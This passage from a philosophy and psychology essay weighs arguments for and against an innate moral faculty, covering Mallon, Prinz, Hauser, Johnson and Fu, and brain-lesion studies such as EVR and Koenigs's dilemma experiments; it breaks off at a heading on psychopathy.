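The philosopher Ron Mallon, in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, accepts that much of moral judgement may be innate, but he finds no evidence for a specialised faculty. He points out that most of the processing in a model like Mikhail's is not specifically moral. We also work out causes and intentions when we follow a film or watch someone cook. Only the last step, from the description of an act to a verdict, could belong to a moral faculty. Mark Johnson also rejects Hauser's proposal.

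Even if the principle of double effect predicted everyone's verdicts, the mind might not contain it. The principle requires that the good outweigh the bad and that the agent not intend the bad. In an example Mallon borrows from Shaun Nichols, one mental system might compare costs and benefits while another reacts to intended harm. People would then judge as if they followed the principle, although neither system contained it. Agreement between people doesn't help decide the matter, because they might share one moral mechanism or many mechanisms with other uses.

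Hauser and colleagues accepted much of this in their reply. They agreed that general abilities supply the description of the act, and said that by "moral faculty" they mean only the mechanisms that combine these descriptions into a verdict. They also agreed that the principles that fit people's judgements may not be the ones people actually use, but argued that researchers have to find principles that fit before they can look for the ones in use. They could not yet say whether their three principles belong to the moral faculty or to the general systems that supply its input. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but Mallon's main point still holds, because none of the online results show that the faculty exists.

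Jesse Prinz's *Resisting the Linguistic Analogy* offers a rival explanation. A child hits her brother, her parents are angry, and she is sad because she depends on their affection. After a few such episodes, the thought of hitting makes her feel bad in advance, which is the beginning of guilt. She also copies her parents' anger when other people hit. All this requires only ordinary emotions, imitation and the ability to recognise actions. In *Is Morality Innate*, Prinz (2007) acknowledges that people everywhere seem to have moral rules, but finds the evidence that morality is innate unpersuasive. Any large society that let its members kill each other would soon collapse, so similar rules could arise in many places without being innate.

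Prinz then explains the trolley results as a conflict between a strong feeling against killing and a weaker one in favour of helping. Few people approve of Frank's push because it is a textbook killing. More approve of Denise's act, which isn't a textbook killing and saves five lives. Prinz suggests that Oscar got less approval than Denise because Oscar's victim is more noticeable, partly because the story introduces him in 20 words and Denise's victim in 10. But the number of words can't explain why Ned got less approval than Oscar, because Ned's victim gets only 16. Prinz says that Ned has to intend the man to be crushed, which makes his act more like a typical killing. Prinz therefore relies on the same difference between means and side effects as Mikhail, but places it in the ordinary concept of killing rather than in a moral grammar.

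He also lists ways morality differs from language. Adults constantly correct children's behaviour but seldom correct their grammar. People who convert to a religion or become feminists adopt new values late in life, apparently without the difficulty adults have learning a second language. Hauser and colleagues reply that nobody had systematically compared how people learn a first and a second morality, so the evidence for this difference is anecdotal.

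Hauser and colleagues' other answer is less convincing. They claim that what Prinz calls a sentiment is the moral faculty they propose, because it must pick out which acts to condemn. But Prinz thinks children build their sentiments out of general emotions and experience. The result could still be a dedicated mechanism in the weak sense, like the machinery for reading, but it would not be the innate one that Hauser and colleagues set out to defend.

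Prinz predicted that cultures would differ by degree in how willing they are to sacrifice one person for several, as they might if people learned these attitudes. The 42-country study found the same order of approval across countries, but large differences in degree. Approval was lower in countries where people find it hard to leave old relationships and form new ones, perhaps because a reputation for sacrificing people would be especially damaging there. The shared order fits Mikhail's view, but Prinz can explain it too if pushing a man is everywhere a more typical way of killing than throwing a switch.

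### Judgements that depend on the order of the questions

A more direct problem for Mikhail is that people's verdicts on one case depend on which case they have just read. For example, people who first consider pushing a man off a footbridge become less willing to approve of turning the trolley, even though the facts about the switch are the same in either order. Butterfill argues in *A Linguistic Analogy* that this should not happen if people correctly identify the structure of each case and apply their principles consistently.

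In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (one of Hauser's co-authors) reported that the order of the cases also influenced professional philosophers, including specialists in ethics. Asking them to reflect before answering didn't remove the effect.

Defenders can reply with Chomsky's distinction between competence, meaning what a speaker knows, and performance, meaning how she uses that knowledge on a given occasion. English speakers stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they take "raced" for the main verb, but the sentence is grammatical, and misreading it doesn't show that they lack a grammar. In the same way, the footbridge story might arouse feelings that interfere with a sound principle. Hauser and colleagues had also anticipated order effects and counted only people's first answers, so those effects don't undermine their figures. But the distinction helps defenders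 only if there is independent evidence of which answers are mistakes. Readers usually accept the sentence about the horse once linguists explain how it works, whereas philosophers who have thought about trolleys for years still disagree about them.

Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, raises a similar objection to Mikhail, citing differences between men's and women's judgements, and people's partiality towards relatives, the young and members of their own group. He concludes that either Mikhail has the wrong list of innate principles or moral judgement does not work like a grammar. Mikhail could treat partiality as interference, as Rawls did when he set aside judgements distorted by self-interest. Mallon objects that if evolution built favouritism towards relatives into the mechanism that produces our moral judgements, then favouritism is part of how the mechanism works, and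 anyone who leaves it out is describing how people ought to judge rather than how they do.

### What would be evidence for a faculty

An injury that damaged only the step from describing an act to judging it would be strong evidence for a special moral faculty. The patient would still see that Ned used the man to stop the trolley, feel fear and sympathy as other people do, and reason normally about money or travel, but she could no longer tell right from wrong. If her emotions were blunted as well, Prinz's account would explain the case equally well.

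Limits on what children can learn would also be evidence for a moral grammar. An innate grammar makes learning easier by ruling some languages out, so an innate moral grammar should rule some moralities out. To test this, researchers could invent a game in which harming someone by accident is worse than harming them on purpose. If children everywhere failed to learn this rule, but easily learned equally complicated and unfamiliar rules about which pieces may move, the difference would be hard to explain by general learning. It would be similarly hard to explain if children with very different upbringings, including those whose parents never drew the distinction, began to distinguish means from side effects at the same age. Defenders of a moral grammar would first have to show that children don't infer the distinction from simpler examples by ordinary learning.

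Hauser and colleagues proposed a test: if their principles are specific to morality, they should not influence judgements about anything else. Cushman and Young, two of the three researchers who had proposed the faculty, ran such a test in 2011 by comparing moral cases with similar ones that involved nothing wrong. In both, people were more inclined to say that someone caused an outcome if he acted than if he failed to act, and more inclined to say that he brought it about intentionally if it was a means to his goal than if it was a side effect. These judgements about cause and intention appeared to account for much of the difference in moral verdicts. General thinking about causes and intentions could therefore produce the patterns that they and Hauser had offered as evidence for the faculty.

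## What is Johnson's argument that there is no moral faculty, and does it succeed?

If ordinary thinking about causes and intentions can produce the patterns in people's moral verdicts, a special moral faculty may be unnecessary. Mark Johnson goes further and argues that people do not have one, in *There is no moral faculty* (2012) and in a chapter with the same title in *Morality for Humans* (2014). His main target is Marc Hauser's *Moral Minds* (2006). Johnson objects that the faculty Hauser proposes conflicts with recent cognitive science, that we can explain moral understanding without it, and that believing in it hinders the search for a better theory.

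### The argument in steps

According to Ellis's review, *'Morality for Humans' by Mark Johnson*, Johnson rejects the division of the mind into faculties, along with the idea that a moral faculty processes experience differently from other faculties. He follows Dewey, who criticised psychologists for explaining behaviour by listing instincts. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey thought that fear of a bear, fear of the dentist and fear of publicity were different things. People run from bears, put off seeing the dentist and keep quiet to avoid publicity, and attributing all of this to an instinct of fear names it without explaining it. Older psychologists had divided the mind into faculties, such as memory and will, in much the same way.

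His argument has five premises:

1. Moral problems are not a distinct kind of problem. People solve them in the same way as other problems about what to do.
2. Moral judgement draws on many mental systems, and each of them also does other work.
3. These systems interact so closely that no part of the process stands out as the moral part.
4. The comparison with grammar gives no good reason to believe in a moral faculty.
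5. Systems that people already had are enough to explain moral judgement.

Johnson, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, concludes that people have probably "recruited a large number of preexisting systems" for the problems they call moral. Suppose a woman hears that her brother has sold their late mother's ring to pay a gambling debt. She remembers what he promised, works out whether he knew she wanted the ring, imagines him with the lender at the door, and gets angry. Outside morality, she also uses memory to find her keys, insight into other people to play cards, and imagination to plan a holiday, and she gets angry with jammed doors.

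Dewey's complaint about empty names doesn't apply to every theory of a moral faculty. Mikhail's theory may be wrong, but it sets out, step by step, how the mind might get from a story about a trolley to a moral verdict.

### Are moral problems a separate kind?

Johnson had defended his first premise long before. In *How Moral Psychology Changes Moral Theory*, he quotes Dewey's remark that moral science is "not something with a separate province", and that even chemistry and statistics belong to moral knowledge when they help us understand the conditions people live in. A town council that finds lead in its water pipes needs chemistry to learn how much reaches the taps, medicine to learn what it does to children, and arithmetic to work out how many streets it can afford to dig up. A critic will say this leaves a purely moral question, such as whether the poorest streets should come first.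 Johnson could reply that the council answers it by weighing competing aims, as a family does when it can't pay all its bills.

He also argues that people borrow their moral concepts from other areas of life. For example, we "owe" someone an apology and "pay back" an insult. Johnson calls this the moral accounting metaphor, in which well-being corresponds to wealth, a good deed earns credit, and justice is a fair exchange. He finds it in Amy Tan's novel *The Joy Luck Club*, in which a young wife, Ying-ying, ends her pregnancy after her husband publicly humiliates her and leaves her for an opera singer. Johnson explains her reasoning as settling an account. Her husband took her most precious possession, her honour, so she takes the most precious thing she can from him, his first son.

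The metaphor shows how people talk and often how they reason, but it is weak evidence against a moral faculty. We also use spatial words for time, as in "a long meeting", yet a small cluster of brain cells keeps the body on a daily rhythm without any metaphors. Baumard and colleagues think a sense of fair terms evolved among people who gathered food together, long before anyone had money. If so, the borrowing may have gone the other way, with people understanding debts partly because they already understood fairness.

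Some research with children suggests that moral problems are a distinct kind of problem. In studies that follow the psychologist Elliot Turiel, children usually say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking without raising your hand would be fine in a school with no rule against it. Adults are less consistent. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked people about a ship's officer who had a sailor whipped. Many more people accepted the whipping when told it happened three hundred years ago, when whipping was legal and common, than when told it happened recently. David Sackris (2024) questions how much the distinction between moral and conventional rules matters. He surveys work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science that has led many researchers to conclude that moral judgement is not a distinctive kind of judgement.

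People could have a moral faculty even if nobody can say exactly where morality begins and ends. They see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, and might disagree about whether a crude doodle is a face, but this isn't evidence against a face-recognition system. Natural selection can build a mechanism around the clear cases and leave its response to unclear ones to chance. A mechanism for condemning intended harm would still be useful if it reacted to a boxing match and ignored tax evasion, though it might not cover everything people call moral.

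Les Beldo also objects to Johnson's first premise in a review of the book, extracts of which appear in *The origins of morality* (Bownds, 2014). If moral problems are no different in kind from others, Beldo asks, why keep the word "morality"? Johnson answers that some things matter more to us because we think our own and other people's well-being depends on them. Beldo replies that looking after well-being is just prudence. He may be right about what Johnson's theory leaves out, but the objection doesn't help the case for a faculty, because a word can be useful without naming a distinct kind of thing. "Weekend" is useful, for example, even though Saturday is not a physically different kind of day from Friday.

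### Kirkby's reply

Hauser can accept Johnson's second premise, because he claims only that the faculty's principles are special to morality, not the systems that supply it with descriptions of acts. Kirkby (2013), in *Why there might be a moral faculty*, replies to Johnson on Hauser's behalf. He finds Johnson's arguments unpersuasive and cautiously concludes that people may have a moral faculty. As Johnson summarises it in *The myth of the moral faculty* (2013), Kirkby mainly objects that Johnson treats what the faculty needs in order to work as if it were part of the faculty. If so, showing that these supporting systems are also used outside morality doesn't show that the faculty is.

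Johnson answers that we cannot usefully separate the supposed faculty from whatever else moral judgement needs. But in simple cases we can. Suppose Tom sees a woman stir white powder into a colleague's coffee, and the colleague dies. Tom believes she mistook poison for sugar and hardly blames her. When he learns that she knew it was poison, he blames her for murder. His belief about her knowledge has changed, but he may have applied the same rule both times. Only what leads Tom from his description of the act to his verdict, rather than what supplied the description, is a candidate for the moral faculty.

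It is harder to say where emotion fits in, and Hauser and colleagues describe three possible roles for it. Tom's anger might make him more willing to believe that the woman knew about the poison. It might be one of the faculty's inputs, under a rule such as "if it feels bad, it is wrong". Or he might get angry only after he has judged her. In *The liver and the moral organ* (2006), Hauser suggested that the faculty produces its judgment before emotion or conscious reasoning plays a part.

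If Prinz is right, however, emotion leads Tom from the description to the verdict. Emotion would then do what Hauser says the faculty does, and people would not need a separate moral mechanism. So Johnson's doubts about separating a faculty from the systems around it are reasonable when applied to emotion, even though they fail for vision or memory. To show that there is no moral faculty, he would need evidence that emotion plays this role, not just a list of the systems that take part in moral judgement.

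Kirkby's objection shows that Johnson hasn't proved his conclusion, but it gives no reason to believe in a moral faculty. The less a faculty has to explain, the harder it is to argue that evolution must have supplied one. If general thinking about causes and intentions explains most of the trolley results, the faculty may supply little more than the rule that intended harm is worse than accidental harm, which children could learn from their parents.

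### Many systems working together

Johnson's third premise concerns how closely these systems are connected. According to a passage from Beldo's review that Bownds reproduces, he thinks moral intuitions involve "far too many complexly interacting multifunctional systems" for anything like a distinct moral faculty to exist. But an ability can rely on many shared systems and still have a dedicated one. To hold a conversation, for example, people have to hear, control their breathing, remember what was said and guess what the other person knows. Hauser and colleagues mention an experiment in which babies less than 48 hours old showed no preference for human speech over rhesus monkey calls. This suggests that the early stages of hearing speech rely on general hearing, but there could still be a special mechanism for grammar at a later stage.

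A faculty might even consist entirely of shared parts, just as a national football team has its own captain and way of playing although all its players also play for clubs. Johnson's word "recruited" suggests a looser arrangement, like neighbours who come out to push a car from a snowdrift, with different people helping the next car. But if moral judgement always used the same systems, connected in the same way, and nothing else used those connections, the arrangement would be more like the team. The systems would form an organised set of mechanisms dedicated to moral cognition, even though each also did other work. Johnson's evidence is about the systems, so it doesn't show whether the connections between them are dedicated.

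This would be a weaker kind of faculty than the one Hauser proposed, because it would need no innate moral principles. Hauser and colleagues had already loosened their proposal by allowing that even the specifically moral part might consist of separate units, some of them available to conscious reflection. They compared this to language, where brain damage can disrupt a person's spelling of vowels or of consonants. The comparison is fair, but the looser proposal is harder to test. Few results could count against a theory that allows for one mechanism or several, and for people being aware or unaware of how they work.

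Two of Hauser's co-authors soon put more emphasis on the variety of systems. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, argue that moral judgement comes from both intuitive and rational processes, and from both emotional and cognitive ones. This view is closer to Johnson's than the idea of a single moral organ was.

### The comparison with grammar

Johnson rejects the comparison with grammar partly because he rejects Chomsky's view of language. He and the linguist George Lakoff have argued since the late 1970s that people think about abstract matters by reusing their systems for perceiving, moving and feeling, as when they treat understanding an idea as "seeing" it. In an interview with Kaag, in *How Metaphors Can Illuminate Neuroscience*, Johnson says that imagination is not a distinct faculty either, because it depends on the same reuse. If grammar also grows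 out of general abilities, comparing morality with grammar can't support the idea of a moral faculty. But this part of his argument remains unsettled, because linguists still disagree about how much of grammar is innate and specific to language.

Johnson has a better objection, which doesn't depend on how language works. Besides snap judgements and the justifications people invent afterwards, he describes a third process, in which people deliberate about how to harmonise conflicting impulses, values and ends. In a passage quoted in *Mark Johnson: Morality For Humans* (2018), he calls this "an imaginative process inextricably tied to emotion and feeling". A man who has eaten meat all his life may think about how farmers keep pigs, imagine giving up bacon, and conclude that his old view was wrong. By contrast, English speakers rarely reflect on a sentence they have always found grammatical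 and decide that it isn't.

Defenders can reply that the faculty supplies the first verdict and general thinking then takes over, just as a writer may revise a sentence that was already grammatical. This reply allows for a moral faculty but makes it less important, because if people reach many of their moral views by deliberation, a faculty for quick verdicts explains only part of moral judgement.

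If the comparison with grammar fails, that removes an argument for a moral faculty but doesn't show that there isn't one. Vision, for example, has a good deal of dedicated machinery even though it isn't much like grammar. Some philosophers still find the comparison worthwhile. In *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, Kurthy (2019) argues that it is the most productive framework for studying moral cognition. The principle in the title is that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. It would be better evidence for a moral faculty if it applied only to morality, but it seems to apply elsewhere too. We would find it odd, for instance, to tell a chess player that she ought to make a move the rules don't allow.

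Johnson's claim that the idea of a moral faculty is counterproductive has even less bearing on whether one exists. According to Beldo, Johnson sees the idea as one more attempt to find immutable moral laws, this time in biology instead of in God's will or pure reason. But a moral faculty would not provide such laws. People innately like sugar, but it doesn't follow that they ought to eat as much of it as they can. A moral faculty might likewise lead people to judge badly, for example by making them care too little about strangers.

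### Recruited systems can become specialised

Even if Johnson is right that morality began by recruiting systems that had other functions, some of those systems may have since become specialised for morality. A moral faculty could have developed this way from systems for attachment, anger and predicting other people's behaviour. Two of the tiny bones in the human middle ear have a similar history. They evolved from bones that formed the jaw joint in our distant ancestors, but they are now used for hearing and have no role in chewing.

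Johnson could answer that there has not been enough time for a moral faculty to evolve. Kitcher estimates that people have had explicit rules for about 50,000 years, which is short for the evolution of a complicated new mechanism. Tomasello's figure of 400,000 years for cooperative foraging would allow more time. Specialisation can also happen within a single life, as when a child learns to read.

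Johnson's last premise, that existing systems are enough, is plausible. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher he draws on, traces moral concern to the attachment of mammals to their young, which in human beings extends to relatives, friends and sometimes strangers. Together with the ability to learn rules and imagine consequences, this attachment seems to explain much of morality. But being simpler counts in this explanation's favour only if it fits the evidence as well as a moral faculty would. It would have to explain, for example, why people in all 42 countries of the trolley survey ranked the three cases in the same order. Prinz offers an explanation, but nobody has shown that it is the right one.

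How much Johnson has refuted depends on what kind of moral faculty we have in mind.

| Kind of moral faculty | What Johnson's argument shows |
|---|---|
| A self-contained organ that does everything from perceiving an act to judging it | Moral judgement doesn't work like this, but Hauser never said it did. |
| Innate moral principles that other systems supply with descriptions of acts | People may not need them. The argument can't exclude them. |
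| Several small mechanisms, such as one for spotting cheats and one for dividing gains fairly | Very little, although such a collection would not be a single faculty. |
| A dedicated mechanism that people acquire by learning, as they do for reading | Very little. Dewey's habits might even produce one. |

The book's conclusion that recruitment is "far more likely" than a distinct faculty is therefore easier to defend than the chapter's title. Johnson gives good reasons not to assume that people have a moral faculty, but does not show that they lack one.

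### Do moral judgements have anything in common?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley reach a similar conclusion using a different argument. In *Are Moral Judgments Unified?* (2014), they point out that researchers often study a few moral judgements, typically about killing or harm, and draw conclusions about moral judgement in general. Generalising in this way makes sense only if moral judgements share some feature that other judgements lack. They consider six candidates: content, how the judgement feels, its force, its form, its function, and the brain mechanisms behind it. They conclude that none unifies moral judgement.

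Some of these have clear problems. Many moral judgements are about harm, but some people also condemn sex between consenting siblings even when it hurts neither of them. Stretching "harm" to include offences against God or nature could account for this, but the word would then cover almost anything people object to. Thinking that a friend should have returned a borrowed book feels nothing like thinking about torture. Moral judgements help to regulate how people treat each other, but so do traffic laws and table manners.

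Johnson argues that moral judgements are too much like other judgements to need a faculty of their own, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley argue that moral judgements are too unlike one another for general conclusions about them. Both could be right. But disunity alone would not show that people lack dedicated moral mechanisms. Memory is also disunited. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no new memories of events after brain surgery, got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, without remembering that he had done it before. Psychologists concluded that people have several kinds of memory. Moral judgement might likewise depend on several mechanisms, some of them dedicated.

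Varied results can also come from a single mechanism. Jokes, threats and proofs differ in content, feeling and purpose, but people use the same grammar to produce all of them. So the sixth candidate matters more to the dispute about a faculty than the first five. Either way, Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley are right that a researcher who finds out how people judge pushing a man off a bridge shouldn't assume that they judge tax fraud in the same way.

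### Fu's case for general learning

Fu's thesis, *Do we have a unified moral faculty?* (2023), concludes that people do not have an innate, unified and domain-specific psychological mechanism for moral cognition. Reviewing the main theories, Fu agrees with Prinz that emotions are important to moral cognition, but denies that moral judgements are based on them. Fu also rejects Mikhail's moral grammar and Baumard and colleagues' theory of fair cooperation, arguing that even if evolution shaped moral thinking, people need not have a mechanism only for morality. For instance, a tendency to cooperate might have evolved along with flexible learning that people use for many other things.

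Fu proposes that moral cognition results from general learning and is open to information from the rest of the mind. For example, someone who learns that fish feel pain may start to see angling differently. Such openness counts against the isolated kind of faculty that Fodor described. Hauser's faculty could still allow for it, because the new fact might change how the mind describes angling without changing the principles it applies to that description.

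Finally, Fu maintains that large language models can already engage in moral cognition, and takes this as further evidence that moral cognition is not domain-specific. If a system without an innate moral faculty can do it, such a faculty is not necessary. But people might still have one, just as birds flap their wings even though aeroplanes show that flight doesn't require it. Language models also learn from what people have written, so if people do have a moral faculty, the models could be imitating its results.

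It is easier to show that a mechanism is not innate, unified and domain-specific all at once than to show that it is none of these. If people had a learned mechanism that dealt only with moral matters, Fu's "No" to the original question would still be correct, because the mechanism would not be innate. But it would contradict Fu's stronger claim that no domain-specific psychological architecture underlies moral capacity. Criticising the existing theories one at a time can't establish that claim, because somebody may think of a better theory. The claim depends on whether general learning can do everything that moral judgement requires.

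### Why more intelligence might not help

Johnson's conclusion does not imply that more intelligent people are better at morality, because two things can be inseparable without increasing together. The publisher of Johnson's book quotes Jay Schulkin, who praises it for showing that "moral appraisals are not separate from intelligence", but Schulkin also mentions aesthetic sensibility, flexibility, imagination and creativity.

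Driving is a useful comparison, since nobody believes that people evolved a faculty for it. Drivers rely on eyesight, attention, memory and the ability to guess what others will do, all of which they use elsewhere. They also need patience and some concern about hurting people, so a brilliant engineer who loses his temper with cyclists is a bad driver. Similarly, Johnson thinks people recruited systems for morality including emotion, attachment and imagination, and a person can reason very well without being especially sympathetic.

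Suppose, for example, that moral competence is the sum of four abilities: reasoning, sympathy, attachment and imagination. Each varies by the same amount from person to person, and none is correlated with the others. The correlation between intelligence and the total is then the sum of intelligence's correlations with the four abilities, divided by the square root of four. If reasoning correlates 0.8 with intelligence and the others not at all, the result is 0.8/2, or 0.40. If imagination also correlates 0.4 with intelligence, the result rises to 0.60. If more intelligent people also form weaker attachments, with a correlation of −0.4, it falls back to 0.40. All three results are compatible with there being no moral faculty.

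Adding the abilities together may also be the wrong model, because strength in one can't always make up for weakness in another. Suppose Anna scores 9 for reasoning and 3 for sympathy, while Ben scores 5 and 6. Anna has the higher total, 12 to 11. But if a person's moral competence is only as good as the weaker of the two abilities, Ben is ahead, 5 to 3, and Anna would gain nothing by reasoning better. If most people reason well enough for everyday moral problems and differ mainly in how much they care about others, intelligence and moral competence could be almost uncorrelated.

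Johnson's own standard for good deliberation allows intelligence to help. *Mark Johnson* quotes him as saying that we can call the outcome of deliberation reasonable when the deliberation took a broad enough perspective. An intelligent person can keep more considerations in mind and foresee more consequences. But she also has to want to know how her decision will affect other people, and to care about the answer when it is inconvenient.

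Fu's view also does not imply that intelligence correlates with better morals. If people acquire morality by general learning, quick learners should pick up the rules around them sooner, including bad ones such as the rule in Huck's Missouri that helping a slave to escape is theft.

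## What do brain injury, psychopathy and brain imaging show?

An injury to the front of the brain can make someone behave much worse while their scores on intelligence tests stay high. Writers cite such cases as evidence that morality and intelligence are separate, and sometimes as evidence that morality has a mental faculty of its own, though the second conclusion needs much more evidence than the first.

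### What a selective loss can prove

Psychologists call it a single dissociation when someone does badly at one task and normally at another. This does not by itself show that the two tasks use different mechanisms, because one may simply be more demanding. A phone with a failing battery may still send texts when it can no longer make video calls, although both use the same battery.

Suppose a second phone can make video calls but can't send texts. A weak battery doesn't explain that, so each task must rely on something that matters less to the other. This pattern is called a double dissociation. Some people with brain damage can't recognise their relatives' faces but can name household objects, while a patient known as C.K. could recognise faces but not objects. Few psychologists would now say that people recognise both faces and objects using one general ability.

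Even a double dissociation doesn't show what else the damaged part does. The phone that can't send texts may have a broken keyboard, which would also stop it from searching the web. A patient's case would support a moral faculty only if the patient lost moral judgement or motivation but still did well at other tasks that require emotion, foresight and an understanding of other people.

### The accountant who lost his savings

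The best-known modern patient is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Loring and Meador (2006) retell his story in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*. He was a successful accountant of 35 when surgeons removed a tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. The damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, just above the eyes.

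EVR went back to work after three months, but soon left to invest in a building partnership with a man his employer had fired, and lost all his savings. Several later employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and his second marriage also failed. He could spend a whole day shaving and washing his hair, and he refused to part with five broken television sets.

Two years after the operation, EVR's verbal IQ was 120 and his performance IQ, which depends less on language, was 108. He also gave sensible answers to social problems. Asked about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a man forced into cannibalism to survive, he replied that a psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient, not to judge him.

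Eslinger and Damasio called EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy", but most of what he did wrong was imprudent rather than immoral. His manners and temper remained appropriate, and Greene and Haidt (2002) note that patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. He had become much worse at getting what he wanted, so by Legg and Hutter's definition he had lost a good deal of intelligence. His case therefore shows that a high IQ does not guarantee moral or practical competence in everyday life, but not that someone can lose their morals and keep every kind of intelligence.

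Single cases are also easy to misread. In 1848 an iron rod went through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. The Harvard surgeon Henry Bigelow examined him and said he had recovered in body and mind, and for twenty years most doctors who cited Gage repeated this. Then Gage's own doctor, John Harlow, reported that he had become rude, obstinate and unable to stick to a plan.

Losing frontal tissue doesn't always make conduct worse. Loring and Meador describe K.M., who injured his frontal lobes at 16 and became epileptic, violent and fond of frightening his neighbours. When he was 27, a surgeon removed about a third of his frontal lobes. His IQ was 83 before the operation and 94 two months after it, though the second test was a different version. He became considerate, and six years later he was one of the more popular people in his village. The removed tissue was scarred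 and had been causing seizures, so taking it out probably let the rest of his brain work better.

### Injury in infancy

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two patients whose problems came closer to a purely moral failure. The first was run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by age three she hardly responded to punishment. She grew up to steal, lie constantly and attack people, and she was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The second had a frontal tumour removed at three months. As an adult he stole, ran up debts, sometimes assaulted people and neglected his child. Neither showed remorse. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, verbal reasoning and memory were mostly unremarkable.

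Unlike EVR, they also reasoned badly about hypothetical cases. On Kohlberg's dilemmas they thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as children of about ten do. In a later study by Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues, people with early damage to the ventromedial area were more willing than others to approve of selfish wrongdoing. One of them thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*.

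The contrast with EVR suggests that people need this part of the brain to learn morality, but that those who lose it as adults can still recite what they learned. Prinz's theory would predict this, since a child who is unmoved by her parents' anger would not learn to feel guilt.

But Anderson's patients also had problems outside morality. Both failed the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning ahead to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, and the first patient had trouble learning from her mistakes in a card-sorting test. Two patients are a very small sample, though Anderson and Tranel (2009) discuss an earlier one, J.P., whose social development was abnormal while most of his other abilities developed fairly normally. Neurologists are also more likely to hear about an injured child who starts stealing than about one who turns out well.

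### Six patients and fifty stories

Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested judgement more systematically in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). They compared six people who had damage to the ventromedial area on both sides, acquired as adults, with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. The six had IQs from 84 to 143, and all had lost much of their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

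All the participants read 50 short stories and said whether they would take the action described in each. Eighteen stories raised no moral issue. Eleven involved a moral but "impersonal" choice, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar so that it hits one person instead of five. The other 21 involved a "personal" one, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

The groups did not differ significantly on the first two kinds. They also agreed on eight of the personal stories. For example, all six patients said no to abandoning a baby just to avoid the work of caring for it. But on each of the 13 harder ones, such as smothering one's own baby to save a number of people, a larger share of the patients said yes.

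The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a healthy person has a 30% chance of saying yes to a story, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A patient's odds would then be 4.7 times that, or about 2, which is a 67% chance. The estimate of 4.7 is imprecise because there were only six patients.

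The result is a problem for one account of the moral faculty. Hauser, one of the researchers, had suggested that the faculty produces moral judgments before emotion plays any part. If so, people with blunted emotions and an intact faculty should have answered normally throughout. The result fits Prinz's view better, although Hauser could still treat emotion as one of the faculty's inputs.

It is less clear that the patients' moral judgement had got worse. A consequentialist would say they got the hard cases right. They were also asked "Would you …?", which is a question about conduct as much as about right and wrong. The wording can matter: *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that, among 102 students who answered both kinds of question, those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they *would* sacrifice someone, but no more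 likely to say that it was *acceptable*.

Better evidence of altered judgement comes from stories about failed attempts. Suppose a woman puts what she thinks is poison in a colleague's coffee, but it turns out to be sugar. Most people condemn her. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that patients with ventromedial damage judge such attempts more leniently than other people. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* suggests that these patients have trouble taking account of anything beyond what is in front of them, including other people's intentions. If so, their leniency may not reflect the loss of a specifically moral rule that intending harm is wrong.

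### Morality, or valuing things in general?

The same patients also make poor decisions when nobody else's welfare is at stake. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players win or lose money by drawing cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid those two and begin to sweat slightly before reaching for one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and show no such warning response.

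Schneider and Koenigs list many similar problems. The patients may prefer one thing to a second and the second to a third, but then choose the third over the first. They keep choosing a food after they are full of it. In an apartment-hunting exercise, they take longer and find fewer suitable apartments. They also discount future rewards more steeply than other people, which would make cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma less attractive to them even if their concern for others were unchanged.

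Blunted emotion can't be the whole explanation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone without feelings should accept any offer above zero, yet these patients reject unfair offers more often than other people. Koenigs and colleagues propose that the patients feel too little guilt and compassion but get angry easily when provoked. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points to another difference, that players of the ultimatum game win or lose real money, whereas pushing someone off a bridge is hypothetical.

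So ventromedial damage affects moral judgement along with much else. This counts against a moral faculty located there, but not decisively, because the area has no sharp borders and an injury usually damages several parts of it. A small mechanism that serves only morality could lie beside one used to value food and money, and the same tumour could destroy both. To find out whether the two are separate, researchers would need patients who had lost one and kept the other.

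Damage to the hippocampus has the opposite effect on responses to dilemmas. The hippocampus is essential for remembering events, and people who lose it also find it hard to imagine detailed scenes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues tested people with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain. These patients approved of sacrificing one person to save others significantly less often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed stronger emotional arousal.

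These results show that damage to different systems can push moral judgments in opposite directions, and both systems have well-established uses outside morality. The results aren't a standard double dissociation, because both groups of patients gave unusual answers to the same kind of task. Dewey thought people deliberate by rehearsing possible actions in imagination, so he would have expected imagination to matter. But people with ventromedial damage also have trouble imagining future events, so poor imagination alone can't explain why the two groups' judgments shifted in opposite directions.

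### What psychopaths know

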